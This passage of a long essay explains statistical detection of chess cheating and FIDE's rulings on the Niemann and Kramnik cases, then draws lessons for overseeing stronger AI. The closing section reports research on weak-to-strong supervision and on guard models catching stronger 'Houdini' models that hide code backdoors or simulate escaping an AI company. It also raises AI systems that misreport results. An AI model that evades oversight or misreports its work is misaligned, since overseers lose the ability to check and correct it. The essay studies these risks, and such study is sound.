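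He corrects for this by estimating young players' real strength. The formula he fitted in late 2020 added points for every month since their ratings had stopped moving: 15 for most teenagers, 20 at ages 12 and 13, and, after a revision, 25 for younger children. He reduces the gains above 2000. In large opens he often adjusts the ratings of more than half the entrants. This protects honest juniors, but the estimates are based on an average child, so one who improves faster can still look suspicious. A child who cheats may also be mistaken for a fast learner.

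Oxera raises a more general doubt about false alarms, citing a 2015 study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro of 120,000 games played before 2005, when cheating with an engine was close to impossible. Oxera reports that Regan's system would have marked at least 92 of the players as suspicious. At a threshold of 4.5, though, the 240,000 performances (two per game) should produce about one false alarm. A result of 92 would mean either that honest players' scores don't follow the bell curve or that the study used a different test or a lower threshold. Regan's own trials support the second explanation, but he designed the system, so an independent check with the current version would be more convincing.

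### Cheats the test misses

Other critics think the test misses too many cheats. Oxera argues that a threshold of 4.5 catches people who cheat heavily, but that those who cheat less may look like honest players having a good week. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch more of them but also flag about 135 of every 100,000 honest performances.

Short samples are one reason cheats escape detection. Goldowsky writes that Regan prefers at least 200 positions but can work with as few as 20. If the average chance of a match is 55%, a player who matches the engine on all 20 moves has a z-score of only about 4, before the correction for related moves. On 50 moves, a player must match about 90% to reach a z-score of 5.

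An accomplice confessed to helping a grandmaster with most of the moves in four games of a 2010 team event. Regan could use 71 moves from those games. The player matched the engine on 71.8% of them, against a prediction of 60.1%, for a z-score of only 2.18. The test of average error gave a z-score of 3.37. The intrinsic rating for those moves was 3240, higher than any human's official rating, while for the other five games it was 2547. Even though the confession told Regan which games to look at, neither z-score would have been enough without other evidence.

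The test is worst at detecting occasional help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) found that in games between engines, one assisted move raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Occasional help can therefore greatly affect results yet leave little trace in a player's overall statistics. Regan told Goldowsky that his regular methods almost never catch an isolated move. So a normal z-score is good evidence against constant engine use but poor evidence against occasional use.

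Better statistics might recover some of the lost power. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, call Regan's system the de facto standard but object that counting matches with an engine's moves ignores the order of play, and that repeatedly testing the same players produces false alarms. Their alternative starts each player's score at 1 and multiplies it after every game by a factor that is large for a surprising game and below 1 for an ordinary one. For honest players the factor averages no more than 1, so an honest player's score has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100, however many games officials test.

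In simulations, none of 400 honest players reached 100 within 60 games. The test caught 98% of players with blatant help, half of them within 14 games, and 46% of those with moderate help. Slight help was essentially undetectable. The simulated players' behaviour followed the pattern the test looks for, so real cheats could be harder to catch.

The guarantee also applies to each player separately, so officials who monitored 100,000 honest players at this level could accuse up to 1,000 of them. They could require a false-accusation rate of 1 in 3.5 million, the same as for a z-score of 5, but by Turk and Polson's formula, catching even a blatant cheat would then take about 48 games instead of 15. Few players complete that many tournament games in several months.

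Machine learning has not solved the problem either. Oxera describes a 2021 study in which Patria and colleagues trained neural networks on 5,000 Lichess games played by cheats and honest players. The networks classified new games correctly only 52 to 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers had to assume that a player banned for cheating had cheated on every move, so they probably mislabelled many examples.

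The same lack of reliable examples makes all of these tests hard to judge. Regan can measure how often his test flags honest players because he has decades of games by people who almost certainly didn't cheat. To measure how often it misses a cheat, he would need many games in which he knew who had received help. Confessions supply a few, but mostly from people who were caught.

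## How chess moves from suspicion to a ruling

A high z-score can draw attention to a player, but people still have to decide whether the player cheated and what to do about it. In tournament chess, a case goes through arbiters, investigators and a disciplinary tribunal. Online platforms investigate and decide cases themselves, mostly in private. Two world champions, one reigning and one retired, have made their suspicions public, and FIDE has ruled on both.

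### During the tournament

Officials first try to make cheating difficult. According to ChessManager's *Anti-Cheating Regulations To Keep Cheating Away*, organisers of even small FIDE-rated opens should separate players from spectators, have a system for random checks and, if possible, send the games for statistical screening. Bigger events add specialist fair play officers. FIDE (2025) told players at the 2025 World Amateur Championships to expect visible and invisible anti-cheating measures, some of them remote.

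Organisers of elite events often delay the online broadcast, typically by 15 minutes, so a helper following the game from outside sees each position too late to send useful advice. The delay doesn't stop a player from consulting a device directly, so arbiters also scan and search players.

Arbiters can penalise a player without proving cheating. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), bringing a phone into the playing hall and refusing a search are both offences. These are much easier to prove than what a player did with a device.

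### From a complaint to a hearing

Anyone with a FIDE registration number can file a complaint, but it must be in writing and give reasons. During a tournament, it goes to the chief fair play officer or the chief arbiter. Afterwards, it goes to FIDE's Fair Play Commission, and the complainant must explain why they didn't complain earlier. The commission can also open an investigation without a complaint.

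A complaint based only on a player performing above their rating counts as manifestly unfounded, and the commission may give the complainant a warning. The commission can send severe or repeated cases to the disciplinary tribunal. FIDE treats an unfounded accusation as severe if it damages or distracts the accused player, which usually happens when the accuser spreads it among other players or posts it on social media.

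Under FIDE's *FPL Procedural Rules* (2023), a panel of up to three commission members investigates without taking instructions from anyone else. The panel considers physical evidence, witness accounts and statistics, and can ask grandmasters for an opinion. If its members all agree that there was no cheating or too little evidence of it, they dismiss the complaint. Otherwise they must tell the accused player about the case and let them respond. The panel then writes a report, and the full commission votes on whether to refer the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission. Everyone who knows about the investigation must keep it confidential until it is over.

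A chamber separate from the investigators decides whether to ban a player for cheating. In National Herald's *FIDE files complaint against Vladimir Kramnik over Naroditsky and Navara allegations*, Yolander Persaud, chairwoman of the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, explained that the accused has up to three weeks to respond to the charges, that a second exchange of statements may follow, and that the chamber then deliberates in private. The parties can appeal to a FIDE appeal chamber and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne.

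Critics think FIDE has given its investigators too much power. Pein (2025), in *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, objected that the commission has more authority over tournaments than the arbiters do. The process is also slow. After the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko was accused of using a phone at the Spanish team championship in October 2024, FIDE suspended him for 75 days. Its final sanction came almost a year after the event, according to Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked*. FIDE revoked his title and banned him for three years, with one year suspended.

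### When a score is enough

Since November 2024, FIDE has presumed that a player cheated if their z-score is above 5 for in-person games or 4.25 for online games. If the Fair Play Commission then opens proceedings, the player has to prove their innocence. Regan's method is the only one FIDE has approved for this purpose.

FIDE puts the odds that a player scoring at the online threshold cheated at about 1,000 to 1. That figure is right only if about one in a hundred online performances involves cheating and nearly every cheater scores that high.

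An innocent player will find the presumption hard to rebut because they can't show that nobody helped them. They may be able to show that their rating was out of date, which is a good defence for a fast-improving teenager, or that they play just as well under close supervision. The commission's decision to open proceedings therefore matters a great deal, because that is when officials can take such explanations into account.

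### How online platforms differ

The largest platform, Chess.com, detects cheating, judges the case and carries out the punishment. It keeps much of its method private.

| | FIDE | Chess.com |
|---|---|---|
| Detection method | Regan's published model and public thresholds | Mostly private |
| Who decides | A tribunal separate from the investigators | The company |
| Usual penalty | Ban from FIDE events | Account closure |
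| Appeal | FIDE appeal chamber, then CAS | To the company |
| Published result | Decision with reasons | Usually a notice on the closed account |

Chess.com has also let titled players who privately confessed to cheating return with a new account. This gives guilty players a reason to confess, but it may also tempt innocent players to do so if that looks like the quickest way back.

A platform with millions of users can't hold a hearing for each case, and someone who plays for fun loses fairly little if it closes their account by mistake. A professional whose account is closed by mistake can lose prize money and face lasting suspicion, so there is a good case for giving professionals more of FIDE's protections.

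In 2022 Chess.com estimated that fewer than 0.14% of its users ever cheat, well below Regan's base rate for online play. The two figures measure different things, and most Chess.com users are casual players with little to gain from cheating. Neither figure measures how many account closures were mistakes. The number of closures doesn't either, since an inaccurate detector can close as many accounts as an accurate one.

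### Feller, Ivanov and Rausis

The grandmaster Sébastien Feller played for France at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. The case against him began when a French federation official came across text messages. His helper, Cyril Marzolo, later confessed to sending him moves in four games, though Feller denied cheating. Those four games gave only modest z-scores in Regan's tests. In 2012 FIDE banned Feller for two years and nine months, Marzolo for a year and a half, and the team captain, Arnaud Hauchard, for three years.

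The statistical evidence against Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated about 2200, was strong, but nobody ever found a device. He beat several grandmasters at a tournament in Croatia in December 2012, and Regan analyzed his moves and found them extraordinarily good for someone with his rating. Officials searched him there and found nothing. He refused full searches at later events, and the Bulgarian federation banned him at the end of 2013. Ivanov denied cheating.

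Igors Rausis, a grandmaster who played for the Czech Republic, saw his rating climb to nearly 2700 in his late fifties, an age when most players decline. The Fair Play Commission was already following him, partly because of Regan's statistics, when officials caught him with a phone at a tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019. He admitted using it during a game. FIDE took away his grandmaster title and banned him for six years.

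Officials could not have convicted Feller on the statistics without the messages and the confession. The statistics helped them decide to watch Rausis, and the phone then provided the decisive evidence. Only Ivanov's case depended mainly on the quality of his moves, and it dragged on for a year until he refused to cooperate. Under the current rules, officials could have penalised him for the refusal alone.

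### Carlsen and Niemann

On 4 September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. The next day Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and posted a video of a football manager saying he will be in trouble if he speaks. Many people took this as an accusation of cheating. The organisers added a 15-minute delay to the broadcast.

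Niemann then admitted cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16, but said he had never cheated in person. On 19 September Carlsen resigned an online game against him after playing one move. A week later Carlsen made the accusation explicit, writing that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. He cited Niemann's unusual rate of improvement and his own impression that Niemann hadn't been tense during their earlier in-person game.

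Regan had checked Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found no evidence of cheating. On 4 October Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games up to August 2020, some of them for prize money. Chess.com had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. It was also not neutral, because it was buying Carlsen's company, Play Magnus, at the time.

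Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others later that month for at least $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023 without deciding whether anyone had cheated, and the parties settled in August. Chess.com let Niemann back on its site but stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game.

In December 2023 FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

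| | Online games | In-person games |
|---|---|---|
| Niemann admitted | Cheating at 12 and 16 | Nothing |
| Others alleged | Chess.com: probable cheating in over 100 games, up to 2020 | Carlsen: implied cheating in their game |
| Investigators found | Chess.com: its own allegation | Regan and FIDE: no evidence of cheating |

Regan's result doesn't prove that Niemann never had help with a move or two, since Regan's test would almost certainly miss that. But no player could meet a standard that required such proof. Niemann's online record made the suspicion more reasonable without showing that he had cheated in St. Louis. FIDE's ruling allowed for suspicion of this kind. Khaled Arfa, who chaired a later FIDE chamber, cited the ruling in FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) as recognising that a player can have sufficient grounds for suspicion even if a full inquiry then finds no cheating.

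### Kramnik's lists and streaks

In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik was accused of cheating on the basis of how often his moves matched an engine's. In September 2023 he began posting his own statistics about other players' games, mostly online ones, on social media. In May 2024 he posted a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays", a play on Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly event. Elsewhere he invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The players he wrote about included Hikaru Nakamura, the Czech grandmaster David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular teacher who denied cheating.

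Kramnik says he never accused anyone. He told the chamber that he was pointing out anomalies for FIDE and Chess.com to investigate, that both had ignored him, and that he isn't responsible for how other people read his posts. He also said Naroditsky and others had repeatedly insulted him. After the ruling, he said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns", according to World Chess.

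The Fair Play Commission asked several experts to assess Kramnik's claims. They concluded that his evidence consisted mainly of winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings, and that the last two were unreliable for proving misconduct. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. FIDE reports that David Smerdon, a grandmaster with a doctorate, applied Kramnik's parameters to the 50 best blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks "entirely consistent with normal statistical variations".

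### Why somebody always has an amazing streak

One of Kramnik's posts ironically congratulated a player on a record of 66 wins in 78 games over five hours. A leading blitz player can reach that win rate, 85%, against much weaker opponents. A player with an 85% chance of winning each game has only about a 1 in 670 chance of winning the next 40 in a row. But people who search a player's whole history for the best streak would find 40 straight wins anywhere in it, and the chance of that is higher.

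If p is the chance of winning each game, the expected number of streaks of at least 40 wins is roughly

number of games × (1 − p) × p^40

The factor (1 − p) is there because each new streak starts after a game the player didn't win. Over 10,000 games, this gives:

| Chance of winning each game | 40 wins in 40 games chosen in advance | At least one such streak in 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 7,500 | 23% |
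| 85% | 1 in 670 | 89% |
| 90% | 1 in 68 | Almost certain |

Among 50 honest players who each win 80% of their games, about 12 would have a 40-game winning streak somewhere in their records. Posting each streak beside the 1 in 7,500 chance of winning 40 games in a row would cast suspicion on about 12 honest players. Those who play the most games will also tend to have the most streaks. FIDE's chamber noted that Kramnik's method inevitably singled out people who play long sessions while streaming.

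Kramnik objected that he looks for "overperforming streaks", in which a player does better than the ratings predict, not simply for winning streaks. This is an improvement because it accounts for the opponents' strength, but it doesn't solve the problem if he still chooses where a streak begins and ends after seeing the results. To solve it, he would have to fix the length of the streaks in advance, count every player and every game, and publish how many streaks he would expect from honest players. An investigator can also use a streak to decide whose future games to check, because nobody has selected those games for their results.

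### The ruling of 3 July 2026

FIDE's management board filed a complaint against Kramnik in November 2025, and the Fair Play Commission added its own in December. A chamber of three people decided on eleven charges:

| Result | Charges |
|---|---|
| Upheld 3–0 | Cyberbullying; failing as a role model |
| Upheld 2–1 | Disrespecting others' dignity; harassment; psychological abuse; unjustified accusations; reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating; failing to cooperate with investigators |
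| Dismissed 2–1 | Breaching the duty of integrity and honesty; breaching the duty of responsibility and accountability; causing reputational harm |

The chamber upheld eight of the eleven charges against Kramnik, but its members often disagreed. Arfa, its chair, would have cleared him on five of those eight. Another member, Alan Borda, would have cleared him of failing to cooperate but convicted him on the three charges that the chamber dismissed. Only Ali Nihat Yazici was in the majority every time, so his vote decided nine of the eleven charges.

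The main dispute was whether publishing statistics amounts to an accusation. The majority held that it can, if someone repeatedly links named players to suspicious results and invites readers to conclude that they cheated. Arfa disagreed, arguing that Kramnik had wanted to prompt an investigation and had reasonable grounds for suspicion, since other leading players had also complained publicly about cheating in Titled Tuesday. The majority answered that general concern about online cheating can't justify naming particular people.

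The chamber didn't rule on whether Kramnik's method works. He had not fully disclosed it and had refused to answer the investigators' questions, so the experts had only fragments to examine. The chamber could consistently leave that question open and still convict Kramnik partly for relying on an unverified method, though Arfa disagreed. Someone who publicly casts suspicion on a player needs good evidence beforehand, and it isn't up to the player or FIDE to prove the evidence worthless.

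The reasoning is less consistent elsewhere. The majority that dismissed the integrity charge wrote that Kramnik had acted with "the utmost integrity, honesty and responsibility" by offering FIDE his help, while a different majority found that he had made reckless accusations.

The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The chamber decided the rules don't allow both a ban and a fine for the same offence. It banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended during a three-year probation, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community.

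Kramnik appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, 2026, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*). By 16 July he had also challenged the ban at CAS, according to Life.ru's *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026. In September Kramnik said he had also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages (РИА Новости, 2026, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*). He had earlier sued Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom for defamation in Geneva.

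### What each mistake costs

Officials can make two mistakes. They can punish an honest player, or they can let a cheat continue. If p is the probability that a player cheated, a ban is justified when

p × harm of letting a cheat go > (1 − p) × harm of banning an honest player

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) requires a tribunal to reach "comfortable satisfaction" that the player is guilty, which FIDE takes to mean 99% to 99.9% certainty in chess. By the formula, this standard makes sense if banning an honest player is 99 to 999 times as bad as missing a cheat.

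A ban should require strong evidence, even though a cheat takes prize money and rating points from many opponents and makes honest players suspect one another. A ban can end a professional's career, and an acquittal years later won't bring back the lost time. Officials can respond to weaker evidence with milder measures, such as searching a player or watching them more closely. These cause an honest player some embarrassment and little else, so a fairly low probability of cheating is enough to justify them.

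A public accusation can do much of the harm of a ban without having to meet any standard of proof. Navara faced no charge of cheating, but he described panic attacks, trouble sleeping and suicidal thoughts in 2024, and his rating fell by 68 points. Kramnik denies accusing him and says Navara blamed FIDE for his distress.

Naroditsky said in his last livestream that he felt people assumed the worst whenever he started doing well. He died in October 2025, aged 29. ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) cites a toxicology report that attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without claiming that the accusations had caused it, and Kramnik denies any connection.

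Friends of Naroditsky told FIDE that he had become obsessed with proving his innocence. He could have done little to prove it. A clean statistical test can't rule out occasional help, and someone who already suspected him might see every good result as new evidence.

### Whom secrecy protects

Confidentiality protects the accused during an investigation. If FIDE's panel dismisses a complaint, it informs the people involved and the player's reputation stays intact. The chamber pointed out that nobody else who runs a cheating-detection system publishes data about named players.

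Once officials have decided to punish a player, secrecy about the evidence makes the decision harder to challenge. A player who doesn't know which games or signals led to an account closure can't point out a mistake, such as an outdated rating or a misidentified account.

Platforms reasonably argue that cheats would adapt if they knew exactly how detection worked, but this justifies withholding some details more than others. FIDE publishes its thresholds, Regan has published his formula, and Lichess has released the code of some of its detection tools. A platform could show a professional the evidence in their own case, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, without publishing its whole method.

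Secrecy can also make a bad detector hard to disprove. Kramnik kept parts of his method secret, so the experts couldn't refute it conclusively, and he could answer their criticism by saying they had misunderstood it. An outsider trying to check a platform's private algorithm has much the same problem, although a platform can at least test its algorithm on far more data.

Chess institutions have sometimes been slow to act or to publish what they found. Chess.com dealt with Niemann's online cheating privately in 2020 and published its findings two years later, during a dispute in which it had a financial interest. FIDE's complaint against Kramnik mostly concerned conduct from 2023 and 2024. The chamber criticised the federation for acting so late and suggested that distress over Naroditsky's death had prompted the complaint. Kramnik says his requests for somebody to check his statistics had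 also gone unanswered.

FIDE and the platforms could publish yearly figures without naming anyone: how many complaints they received, how many they dismissed, how long cases took, and how many decisions they reversed on appeal. Players could then judge whether the system works, and players cleared by investigators would stay anonymous.

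## What chess implies for overseeing stronger AI

Chess officials can investigate hidden engine help because they have a stronger machine that everybody trusts and decades of honest games to compare with. People who oversee AI systems in hospitals, laboratories or software companies often have neither. The chess evidence suggests four inferences that might help them, but each needs testing against evidence from other fields:

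- Human skill survives where people have to perform without help.
- A person can grade a stronger machine only with another machine they trust.
- Human approval of each decision adds little once the gap in ability is wide.
- People can detect hidden machine help if they have a good model of unaided behaviour.

### Professional chess as a model case

Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, argues that professional chess is a model case for the arrival of superhuman AI. He doesn't expect every field to look like chess. His point is that chess has already gone through the whole change, so researchers can use it to work out what to look for elsewhere. He drew on forums, interviews and 271 hours of commentary from title matches and Candidates tournaments between 2013 and 2024, and he describes four phases:

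| Phase | When chess was in it | What humans could add |
|---|---|---|
| AI too weak to be useful | Before the 1980s | Everything |
| Humans with AI beat humans alone | 1980s and 1990s | Most of the judgement |
| AI stronger overall, with gaps | 1997 until neural-network engines | Long-term plans and intuition |
| AI superiority | Since then | Nothing that improves the moves |

In the last phase, according to Anicker, engines alone determine what counts as good chess. In 2013, commentators at the title match worked without an engine, and viewers running one at home could see their mistakes. The next year's broadcast added a bar showing the engine's evaluation but not its moves. Commentators now usually start from the bar, and they take back an opinion when the bar moves against it. To praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they call it good "practically speaking".

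The commentary is good evidence that people defer to engines, but weaker evidence that nobody can improve on an engine's analysis. For the second claim, Anicker relies on remarks by elite players. Some correspondence players disagree, and their drawn games can't show who is right. The difference between an AI system's authority and its ability matters more outside chess, where people might start deferring to a system before anyone has shown that it is better than they are.

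In an essay for Persuasion, Francisco Toro predicted that the lawyers and doctors of 2050 would be much better than today's, because AI had "turbocharged" human mastery of chess. The measured improvement among the top 20 players is too small to justify that word. The comparison is also flawed because grandmasters use engines to prepare and then play alone, whereas Toro's doctors would consult AI while treating patients. They would be closer to centaurs, teams of a human and an engine, and in chess it is unclear whether the human still contributes anything to such a team.

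### Where other work differs from chess

Anicker himself objects that people watch chess because they care about the players, which is why superhuman engines didn't put grandmasters out of work. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, and an employer who can get it more reliably from a machine has no similar reason to keep a person in the job. Chess is therefore poor evidence that other professions will survive. It may also make us too optimistic that people will remain skilled, because audiences and sponsors indirectly pay for the thousands of hours that chess professionals spend learning to play unaided, while a hospital would have to decide to pay for its doctors to practice that way.

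Chess also has fixed rules, and every game ends in a result that both players accept, so people could establish that engines were stronger. A business strategy or a public health policy may take years to show results, and people may still disagree about whether it worked. Anicker expects people in such fields to keep their authority for longer, since no rating can prove that a machine has overtaken them. But the lack of a rating also makes it hard to notice that an overseer has fallen behind.

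Chess players have learned the limits of their engines partly by trusting bad lines and losing games, which does little harm. People can't learn to oversee a power grid this way, because even a few failures could hurt many people.

The most serious objection to the comparison with chess is that nothing in a chess engine's design rewards misleading the user. Stockfish's developers built it to choose good moves, and its evaluation is the same whether or not the user believes it. An AI system trained on human approval could learn to produce work that looks better than it is. Chess offers little evidence on this problem beyond a few informal exercises with dishonest advisers, in which the weaker players mostly did badly.

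*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, August 2026) surveys AI systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results. King sees the same difference between science and other uses of AI, arguing that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest", meaning that an experiment may be noisy but the physical world isn't trying to deceive the researcher, as opponents in business, politics or war may be. This protects people only if they can trust the record of the experiment. If the AI system being overseen also runs the laboratory and writes the report, it could misreport the results.

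### Doctors who work without AI on some days

The best evidence against the first inference comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tracked this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

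In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

These doctors still had to work unaided about half the time, so the result seems to contradict the chess evidence. But the study compared two periods, and other things besides the software changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The review *Augmentation or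 erosion* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload affected every examination. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looked so good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it. Their study can't distinguish between these explanations. Doctors still found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

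A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones:

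| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The rate after AI did not differ significantly from the rate before in either Norwegian group. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Those doctors were also gaining experience throughout, and some did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

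If both results are right, the most likely explanation is that doctors pay less attention while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors lose motivation, focus and a sense of responsibility. A hospital might therefore see no lasting loss of skill but still get worse results on days when the software fails.

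Neither study shows what happens to people who learn the job with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with computer-aided detection later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. King worries about junior scientists, who acquire judgement through routine work such as cleaning data and running experiments. If AI does all of that work, they may be unable to tell when it has gone wrong.

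The first inference therefore needs a condition. Working without AI probably protects skill only if someone measures the unaided work and the result matters to the person doing it. Professional chess players compete unaided and find out within hours how well they did, in public and with money at stake, whereas a doctor who misses an adenoma may never hear about it. The chess-club experiment also suggests this, since players who knew they would have no help in real games still relied on it during practice.

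### Weaker models as teachers and guards

A club player can't tell whether Stockfish's move is better than a grandmaster's, but can use another engine to compare them. AI developers face the same problem when they can't judge a model's work, and they have experimented with weaker models as stand-ins for human overseers.

Weak-to-strong generalisation, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, is research on whether a strong model can surpass a weak supervisor after training on that supervisor's answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, partly with chess puzzles. They trained a small model on correct solutions and had it label new puzzles, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels and calculated

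performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student's ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct solutions. If the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, the student solves 50%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Chess was one of the harder cases. With the weakest supervisors, the students recovered almost none of the gap, and they recovered more than 40% only when student and supervisor were close in ability. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap on chess puzzles but a larger share on language tasks. Training a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, worked better on the puzzles than a single large step. The percentages are out of date because they come from 2023 models that had to name a move without searching.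 None of the models was trying to hide anything, so the experiment tested only whether a cooperative student could learn from a weak supervisor.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between a guard and an opponent, called Houdini, that tries to evade it. The paper uses the Elo formula to relate the gap between their ratings to the guard's chance of winning. It gives each model a separate rating for each role and compares these with the model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots.

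In one of the four games, the guard had to find a backdoor that Houdini had hidden in a computer program. In another, the guard judged a debate between two models arguing for opposite answers. The others were the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, and a simulated escape from an AI company. With Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in the debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor and 9.4% for the escape. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

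These figures already assume the best possible use of intermediate models. In what the researchers call nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Take a total gap of 400 points, and suppose that extra ability helps guards and Houdinis equally:

| | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 points |
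|---|---|---|
| Catching is as hard as hiding | 9% | 24% × 24% = 6% |
| Catching is much easier, worth 400 points to the guard | 50% | 76% × 76% = 58% |

Intermediate steps help only if the task favours the guard. Otherwise, each step adds another chance to fail. Chess gives the guard no such built-in advantage.

Engels and colleagues also expect that in some tasks extra ability eventually stops helping. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is more intelligent. Correspondence chess is now close to this point, because a much more powerful computer no longer beats a good one. An overseer would be fairly safe in such a task even against a far more capable system, but nobody knows which important tasks are like that.

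The estimates come from simplified games in which researchers instructed models to misbehave. Real backdoors can spread across many files, and another AI model judged whether the escape had succeeded. The research supports the chess evidence on one point, which is that a weaker overseer quickly becomes less effective as the gap in ability grows, unless the task makes checking easier than cheating.

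A second machine also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two machines each miss one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But machines trained on similar data may miss mostly the same errors, so that together they still miss nearly one in ten. King makes this point about scientists and AI systems that rely on the same literature. Chess players have had some protection from this problem because Stockfish and Leela evaluated positions differently.

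### Proofs that a simple program can check

Mathematics shows that the trusted machine doesn't have to be as capable as the one it checks. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel tests each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. It can check a difficult proof without being able to discover one, just as a program that contains only the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate without being able to play well. In one project described by Lean, people set the direction, AI systems write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs.

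In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* one day after its release, before anyone could have read it.

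People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they care about, but this is a much smaller job because they need to understand only the statement and its definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean's library, so mathematicians could examine one before any proof existed.

Such checking also deals with much of the problem of misleading AI. The checker rejects a false step whether the system made a mistake or was trying to deceive, unless the step exploits a flaw in the checker. Mathematicians have begun to wait for this confirmation. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborators published three results in September 2026 but held back a fourth, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because Lean had not finished verifying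 it.

Few other tasks allow anything similar. Nobody can state "this treatment is best for this patient" precisely enough for a program to prove it. Where no formal check exists, people can sometimes judge a system by its results, as chess players do when they let two engines play a position out. The second inference is therefore too strong. A person can grade a stronger machine with a simple checker or a trustworthy final result, and needs another capable machine only when neither is available.

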